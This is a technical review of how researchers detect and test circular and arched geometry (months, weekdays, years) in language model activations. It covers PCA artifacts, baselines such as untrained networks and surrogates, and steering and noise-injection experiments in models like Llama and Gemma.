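Changing one similarity turns the arch into a ring. If the 1950s and 1980s had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.125, as they would if time ran in a loop, the first two eigenvalues would both be 0.75 and the decades would lie at the corners of a square.

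The same thing happens with any number of values. Let C(m) be the similarity between two values that are m steps apart, and ignore the ends of the row for now. For a wave of any frequency k,

Σ C(m) cos(k(x + m)) = cos(kx) Σ C(m) cos(km),

because the sine terms for m and −m cancel. Multiplying the wave by the similarity matrix therefore gives back the same wave times a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived a similar link between principal components and waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every site.

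When similarity falls off exponentially with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. On a loop, the sine and cosine of the slowest wave share the largest eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. On a row with two ends, the first component is roughly half a wave and the second is roughly a full wave, and plotting them against each other gives an arch.

Statisticians call the arch a horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, transformed these distances so that large ones levelled off, and applied classical scaling, which produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

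To explain this, they modelled politicians as evenly spaced points on a line from left to right. They proved that the leading components are close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is the position on the line, from 0 to 1. If the distances did not level off, classical scaling would return a straight line. They also mention a more general result for their similarity matrix, that the first component always rises steadily and the second has a single peak or trough. Plotting one against the other therefore always gives a horseshoe.

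The order of the members along the horseshoe mostly agreed with an outside group's ratings of their politics, although it separated two groups of Republicans who had similar ratings but voted differently. The bend itself adds no information about politics in this model.

### Random walks and phantom oscillations

PCA of the raw votes also gives horseshoes, without any transformation of the distances. In the model of Diaconis and colleagues, each bill splits the line of politicians at a random point, so the number of disagreements between two politicians is proportional to the distance between them on the line. Each disagreement adds the same amount to the squared distance between their voting records, so the distance between the records grows only as the square root of the distance on the line.

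A random walk in many dimensions has the same property, because each random step is nearly at right angles to all the others. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of such a walk. In a long walk, the kth component is a cosine with k half-waves and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first accounts for 61% and the second for 15%. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure formed by two oscillations at right angles. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

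The random walk's steps must be independent, average to zero, and spread over far more dimensions than there are steps. With a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of an ordinary walk. If the walk is pulled back towards a centre, the components are still waves, but the variance is spread more evenly among the leading ones. With the strongest pull, the points become independent samples and no wave stands out.

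A model could therefore produce a smooth arch for historical years if each year's activation were the previous year's plus a random step. hardmath123's *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* gives an example from genetics, where a 1994 book reported periodic patterns found by applying PCA to human genes.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from data that contain no oscillation. This happens when signals vary smoothly over time or space, or when brief signals are shifted in time relative to one another. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

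The effect of time shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response z(t), scaled by aᵢ, but with a small delay or advance τᵢ. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

PCA finds a second component even though there is only one signal. This component is shaped like the signal's slope z′(t), which rises and then falls below zero. In a memory experiment, the second and third components resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading component, probably because researchers had pooled neurons from different recording sessions.

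### Why held-out tests don't detect this

If years form a random walk in a model's activations, new sentences about the same years will produce the same arch. The cross-validated PCA described earlier will also confirm the arch, because each year's average activation stays the same across sentences.

Holding out whole values is not always enough either. Suppose the average activations for the days of the year form a random walk from 1 January to 31 December, so they do not close into a ring. A researcher leaves out March and fits the remaining days to a circle with the smallest possible weights. On each axis, the squared length of the weights is proportional to the sum of the squared jumps between successive projected days. The smallest weights therefore spread the jump across the gap evenly, so the March dates land in order on a straight line between the end of February and the start of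 April. Each date is at most 4% of the circle's radius from its correct position, even though the activations contain no ring.

Leaving out December gives a different result because a random walk has no later dates to pull the projection forward. Every December date therefore lands at the position of 30 November. On a real ring, December would fall between November and January, so a test for a ring should leave out the stretch where an ordinary sequence would end.

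Researchers can also use a line to check whether the sequence closes. They fit the dates to a line that runs from January to December, then repeat the fit with every other starting month, such as July to June. If the activations form an evenly spaced ring, every starting month gives about the same fit. If they form an arch that is open at New Year, the line starting in January should fit best.

### Circles from word counts

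Karkada and colleagues explain why similarity might depend on distance in language models in the first place. They begin with word embeddings, which simple algorithms such as word2vec learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, these algorithms approximately learn the matrix

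Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Mᵢⱼ is zero when words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 when they appear together twice that often. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot product of the two words' embeddings equals Mᵢⱼ.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. March and April would then appear together as often as September and October, after allowing for how common each word is. Under this assumption, M is a similarity matrix whose entries depend only on distance, so the components of the embeddings must be waves.

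Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time for both months and years. For a cyclic concept such as months, the nth wave in the embeddings then has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The first pair of waves forms the circle, and the weaker, higher-frequency waves add ripples in further dimensions. A sequence of years has a start and an end, so its embeddings form an open, rippled curve.

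The theory also explains why a linear probe can decode the year from a curved shape. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding higher-frequency waves improves the approximation. A successful linear probe is therefore not evidence that the model stores years along a straight axis.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, and with activations from Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, months formed a ring and years formed a rippled curve. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched the data, but the overall scale usually did not, partly because the real matrix M has negative eigenvalues. The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, and Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the many articles about those years.

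They then removed the direct evidence about months by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words make this possible. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

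Karkada and colleagues conclude that the circle is real and comes from the statistics of language, through a hidden variable (the time of year) that affects many words at once, rather than from overfitted noise or PCA. But a circle in a large model is weak evidence of sophisticated processing, since an algorithm that only counts pairs of words learns it too.

The case is strongest for word embeddings, where it rests on a proof and on experiments that altered the co-occurrences directly. For Gemma 2 2B, the main evidence is that its shapes resemble the predicted ones. Many processes produce similar waves, and Dyer and Kording warn that "diverse datasets can yield similar principal components". Training a language model on text with altered seasonal statistics would test the explanation more directly.

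Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues reached a related result in *From data statistics to feature geometry* (2026). According to Karkada and colleagues' summary, the paper reports cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and finds that nonlinear autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input) learned circles by approximately performing PCA. This suggests that correlations between features can produce a ring even when the training task is unrelated to calendars.

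### Which baseline answers which question

Each baseline keeps some properties of the original analysis and removes others, so beating it is evidence only about what it removed.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a better result than the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the activations | the activations carry some information about the concept |
| Smoothness-preserving surrogate | how similarity falls with distance between values | the shape has features beyond order and smoothness |
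| Covariance-matched noise | the variance along every direction | the points form more than a shapeless cloud |
| Input embeddings | the vectors for the tokens before the first layer | later layers have added to the shape |
| Untrained network | the architecture, tokens and prompts | training produced the shape |

Shuffling labels destroys smoothness as well as meaning, so any smooth pattern outperforms the shuffled data. Tests for rhythms have the same problem. Shuffling the time points destroys all structure in time, so a slow drift with no rhythm can pass the test.

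A surrogate is artificial data that keeps a chosen property of the real data. To make a smoothness-preserving surrogate for years, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Average the activations for each year and compute the similarity of every pair of years.
2. Replace each similarity with the average for all pairs that are the same number of years apart.
3. Generate random vectors with these averaged similarities, after setting any negative eigenvalues of the matrix to zero.
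4. Run the original analysis on these vectors.

If an arch appears equally clearly in the surrogate, smoothness is enough to explain it. Kinks at the world wars would disappear from the surrogate, because the second step removes anything specific to particular years. If the data are months rather than years, the researcher should check what the surrogate preserves, because December and January are very similar, and that similarity would survive the averaging and produce a ring again.

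Another method is to shift the data without scrambling it. The documentation for MNE, software for analysing brain recordings, describes shifting each trial by its own offset and wrapping the end around to the beginning. This keeps the structure within each trial but breaks the alignment between trials. Shifting all the labels around the calendar by the same amount is useless for testing a circle, because it only rotates the target.

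Researchers can compare the data with covariance-matched noise to test whether the points form a ring or a cloud of the same width. PCA directions alone cannot distinguish the two shapes. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur that all have the same principal components.

Comparing a layer with the input embeddings can show what the earlier layers contributed. For example, "May" is out of place among the months in word embeddings because the word has another meaning. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B, so the layers had used context to improve the ring. If the ring were equally clear in the input embeddings, finding it at layer 19 would not show that the layers had built it.

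### Networks that have learned nothing

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The paper studies physics-informed neural networks, which are small networks that take a position and a time as input and are trained to satisfy an equation, such as the one for the spread of heat. It uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders to test whether the networks' activations encode physical quantities, such as the slope of the solution.

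Every quantity tested passed the shuffle test, scoring more than five standard deviations above data in which its values were shuffled across positions and times. Any network of this kind computes many smooth functions of its inputs, so a smooth quantity is easy to read from it even before training. The same analysis was therefore run on 5 untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations, and a result had to beat 95% of these to pass.

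Of 25 quantities, 16 passed this stricter test with linear probes and 13 with the best single direction from a sparse autoencoder. For the heat equation, probes had an R² close to 1 on held-out points in every network, including the untrained ones. The trained network had still learned the equation, with an error of about 0.1%. Failing to beat an untrained network therefore doesn't mean a network learned nothing, because the quantity may be easy to read even without training.

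Other quantities clearly depended on training. Patil and colleagues wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. For one equation, probes recovered the diffusion term, which describes how sharp features smooth out, with an R² of 0.991. The threshold from the comparison networks was 0.149.

Language models have a similar problem with tokens. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described when each direction was active and used the description to predict new cases. In many settings, especially with larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

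Accuracy fell to near chance in a further control that replaced the embedding with fresh noise every time a token appeared. This suggests that the random networks scored well because each token always had the same embedding, which random layers largely preserved. The directions found in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

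An untrained model gives each weekday token a random embedding, and random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another. Activations recorded at the weekday token itself should therefore form seven unrelated clusters, like those in the earlier heptagon example. A supervised projection could fit these clusters to a ring and pass a test on new prompts even though the model has learned nothing, so running the same analysis on an untrained model would reveal that the ring doesn't depend on training.

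The way text is split into tokens also affects the geometry of activations in trained models. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. For US states, the first component separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, and they left this component out of their maps. Both patterns would replicate on new prompts even though neither comes from history or geography.

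In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment. They kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. In some versions, the random directions had the same covariance as the activations. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

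However, one of their baselines is only partly random, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. A direction can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The versions with completely frozen directions are a stricter test.

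A trained network can have a clear advantage over an untrained one just because it has learned simple word statistics. To test whether a large model's ring for months reflects more than these statistics, a researcher could compare it with the ring in shallow word embeddings trained on the same text.

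## Whether the model uses the fitted shape

A ring can pass every check described so far even if the model doesn't use it. Held-out data and controls show what a researcher can read from the activations. To find out what the model uses, the researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. Even a successful intervention may show only that the model uses certain directions, not that it uses the shape fitted in them.

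### Three claims about a ring

A researcher who reports a weekday ring could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The plane contains the day | predict the day from the positions of held-out prompts in the plane | accuracy well above a suitable control |
| The model uses the plane | add noise in the plane, or swap in the position from another prompt | answers get worse, or change to match the other prompt |
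| The model uses the ring | move along the ring and stop between days | equal steps have similar effects, and points between days act like intermediate values |

A model can use the plane without using the ring. Suppose later layers map each of the seven clusters to its own label. Replacing Monday's position with Thursday's would then change the answer to the one for Thursday, however the clusters were arranged in the plane.

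Some interventions test how the values are arranged but not the space between them. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit of a number on its own circle, and that adding 5 to a digit on this circle often changes the number accordingly. Adding 5 is half a turn, so it moves 3 to 8 and always lands on another digit.

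### Noise in the fitted subspace

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether a model uses the directions that SMDS finds. They added noise to the first-layer activation at the last token of each date or time and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The noisy activation was x′ = x + W⁻¹ε, where ε is Gaussian noise in the m-dimensional space and W⁻¹ (presumably a pseudo-inverse, since W is not square) maps it to the full activation space. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and three tasks it did well on, which covered dates, seasons and parts of the day.

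Accuracy fell steadily as noise in the fitted subspace grew, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace of the same size had no detectable effect below 100 dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the fitted subspaces are critical for understanding time.

The result is good evidence that the model uses information in these directions, but weak evidence about the shape. Gaussian noise pushes a date along the ring, off it and across it, so it would do damage whether the activations formed a ring or twelve unordered clusters. The choice of layer makes the cluster explanation more likely, because the last token of "the 16th of January" is "January", and its activation in the first layer is still close to that word's embedding. Noise there mainly makes the months harder to tell apart.

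The random subspace is also a weak control. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation σ along each of m random directions in a space of d dimensions. On average, its standard deviation along any direction the model uses is σ√(m/d). With m = 2 and d = 3,072, that is about 0.026σ, so noise in two random directions would have to be about 39 times as strong to disturb a given direction as much as noise added along that direction. With m = 100, it is 0.18σ, which may explain why noise in random subspaces began to have an effect at about that size.

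The amount of noise may also differ between the two subspaces. In the fitted subspace, W⁻¹ sets the scale, so noise with σ = 1 moves a date by about the radius of the circle on each axis of the picture, however small that movement is in the activations. A random subspace has no such scale. Tiblias and colleagues call the noise in the two subspaces "equivalent", but their description of the experiment does not include how they matched it.

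A better control would add noise of the same length along other directions in which the activations vary just as much. Twelve month tokens differ along up to 11 directions, and a flat ring occupies two of them. If noise in the other nine did as much harm as noise in the ring's plane, the model would be using the identity of the month, and the ring would have no special role.

The time-of-day task shows how much the choice of token matters. Noise barely affected performance, even when Tiblias and colleagues added it to the whole activation. They point out that the last token of "19:37" contains only the minutes, while the hour is usually enough to answer the question.

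### Fit scores and accuracy

Tiblias and colleagues also compared fit scores with accuracy. In the three instruction-tuned Llama models, the only ones that beat chance, the rank correlation was 0.513 (p = 0.017). In the three models of the main analysis, which include only one of those Llamas, it was −0.034. Qwen2.5-3B had the best date circle of these three but answered no better than chance. They suggest that most models organise the information well but some fail to use it when they answer.

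The positive correlation mixes different tasks, so it is weak evidence that the model uses the fitted shape. Its p-value corresponds to 21 points, which would fit seven tasks in each of the three models. Tasks with four labels, such as seasons, get high fit scores on almost any shape, and they may also be easier to answer. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two of the three tasks chosen for high accuracy have four labels. Comparing many models or training stages on one task would avoid this problem. The comparison should also include activations from wrong answers, which the SMDS fits left out.

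### Steering along a curve

Steering can test the shape more directly, because the researcher chooses where to move each activation. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations in layer 28, near the end of the network, over all questions with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through them. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer, after taking the square root of each probability so that ordinary distances would be meaningful.

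They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the model's output was from the curve of its normal outputs. The average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, letters and ages, the average distance was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

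Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through the normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

These experiments show that the interior of the ring is a bad place to put an activation, but they provide less evidence about the arcs. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the output should pass through those days in order even if the stretches between them are meaningless. A useful comparison would be a path of straight segments through the same averages, which would visit the same days without following the curve between them.

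They also found that the distance between two days along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distance between activations. Distance along a curve adds up the steps between neighbours, so both distances grow with the number of steps and would be correlated even if the curves had unrelated shapes. Drawing both curves through the days in the same wrong order would show how much of the 0.99 comes from this.

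In one experiment, they assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on it. The model's activations came to resemble the grid, and steering along the fitted surface changed the predicted position in one direction while leaving the other almost unchanged. Word statistics from training cannot explain this arrangement, because the grid existed only in the prompt.

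Modell used the Manifold Probe to find a curve for release years in Llama-2-7b, then steered the model along it. He took 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and changed the activation at the last token of each title. He measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of his target. The effect was greatest at layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20, probably because the model had by then copied the date to later tokens. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year, except when he steered towards the 1950s.

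The curve has few gaps, because the dataset contains about 420 works for each year. But Modell added 100 × φ̂(z) to each activation, and by the method's own equations φ̂(z) is already the full displacement that year z normally causes. The steered activations therefore lay far outside the curve, in the direction of the target year, which makes it harder to link the results to the curve. The comparison between steered and unsteered runs supports the claim that these directions affect the answer. Steering by the same amount along a single straight direction for time would show whether the curvature helps.

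### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs of the weekday ring directly. They built the curve the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered much earlier in the network, at the weekday token in layer 2, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence in layer 28. Most of their results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated the main measurement on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

They start from earlier findings that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in stable regions. A small push has little effect on later layers inside such a region but a large effect near its edge. If the ring were continuous, equal steps along it should have similar effects everywhere. If there were instead seven separate states, one for each day, the effects should be small near each day and large in between.

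They found the second pattern. As they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near one day, changed quickly on the way to the next, and then levelled off again. The contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final step that turns activations into words.

The Jacobian, computed across the area around the ring, is a table of how much each coordinate in layer 28 changes when each coordinate in layer 2 changes slightly. Its overall size had seven low points, one at each day. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

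| Sensitivity between days, relative to sensitivity at the days | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| In a random direction at right angles to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Overall size of the Jacobian | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern along the ring is large in two models. The differences in other directions are modest, and GPT-2 XL has almost none. Weekday names in the output account for a substantial part of the effect, but the seven peaks remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names.

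Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift activations towards Sunday, so Gupta and colleagues next tested whether the arcs might represent time of day. They used sentences such as "It was 9 p.m. on Monday", with 22 different hours. The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If noon were at a day's average position and time ran evenly around the ring, midnight would be about 26° away. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

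Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. In a steering test on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length in the direction that separates late from early times, with its component along the ring removed, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day in directions other than those of the ring.

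As the wording became more balanced between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," activations moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. They ended 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the wording indicated a single day. This suggests that the arcs do not represent uncertainty between two days. The pattern was clearest for days two or three apart, because neighbouring spokes are too close together to separate well.

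Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. At first the arcs between days looked occupied, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters, because the preceding text had shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring.

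A monitor that applies one fixed projection to ordinary text would therefore often place the word "Monday" between Monday and Tuesday. That position would reflect the surrounding words rather than a time between the two days.

### Why late steering looks smooth

Gupta and colleagues can explain the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues without a continuous ring. Near the output, changing the activation changes the word probabilities almost directly, so moving gradually from one answer to another gradually mixes the two. Steering in an early layer leaves many more layers that can suppress small differences or amplify large ones. On the same arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues found that steering the weekday token in layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering the answer position in layer 28 changed it smoothly.

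The two experiments also change different things, since the weekday token contains the day named in the question and the answer position in layer 28 contains the day the model is about to give. Steering the weekday token changed the answer correctly about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the answer position worked only after layer 18.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a single, discrete concept that is especially likely to form separate states. They suggest testing colour, a continuous concept, next. Researchers do not fully understand why stable regions form, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The high sensitivity between days could partly reflect the curve that Gupta and colleagues fitted. The experiments on time of day and natural text are stronger evidence because they depend less on sensitivity.

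### Adding months without the circle

The circle also suggests that a model could add six months to August by rotating halfway around it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes earlier research on small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around. That research proposed an angular method called "Clock" and a rival called "Pizza". In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours by rotating around the circle.

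Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. Before that layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), swapping in the month or the number of months from another prompt produced the corresponding answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping in the starting month worked far less often, but swapping in the result worked almost every time.

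They looked for the circle with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues had used. They found it at the token for the starting month or day throughout the network. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. Not finding it earlier is weak evidence by itself, because the probe uses only the top five principal components and could miss a ring in directions with less variance.

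The swaps between tasks are more convincing. When Feucht and colleagues put the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they put the result from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 or, oddly, 114 in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would be at the same point on a circle with a period of 12 months.

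Circles do appear in this calculation, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone and used them to steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, links the shared mechanism to the limited number of parameters available during training.

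The study covers one model and only questions that involve adding time. It does not explain how the model turns 14 into February, and the model could still use a calendar circle in that step.

### What each side can still maintain

These results conflict less than they seem to. All twelve people who wrote *Arithmetic in the Wild* also worked on the manifold steering paper. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ring represents the day or month in the question, a separate mechanism does the addition, and another ring appears near the output. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, after the model had finished the calculation. They acknowledge that they changed outputs directly and did not test the intermediate quantities a model computes.

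Those who think the geometry matters can still argue that the order of the days is real, that the model uses the directions containing it, and that steering through the days' averages in order gives more natural outputs than cutting across the ring. They can also cite ages, release years and grids learned from a prompt, none of which Gupta and colleagues tested. Sceptics can argue that the arcs of the weekday ring have no known meaning, and that a clear circle doesn't show how a model calculates. Both sides accept that the weekday ring exists, so neither position depends on overfitting.

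For a continuous concept, a researcher could combine steering with the held-out blocks described earlier. They would fit a curve for release years without any works from the 1970s, steer activations to the middle of the gap, and see which years the model gives. Answers around 1975 would be evidence that points on the curve between samples also represent years. A jump from 1969 to 1980 would suggest that the fitting method had drawn the curve through a region the model doesn't use to represent years.
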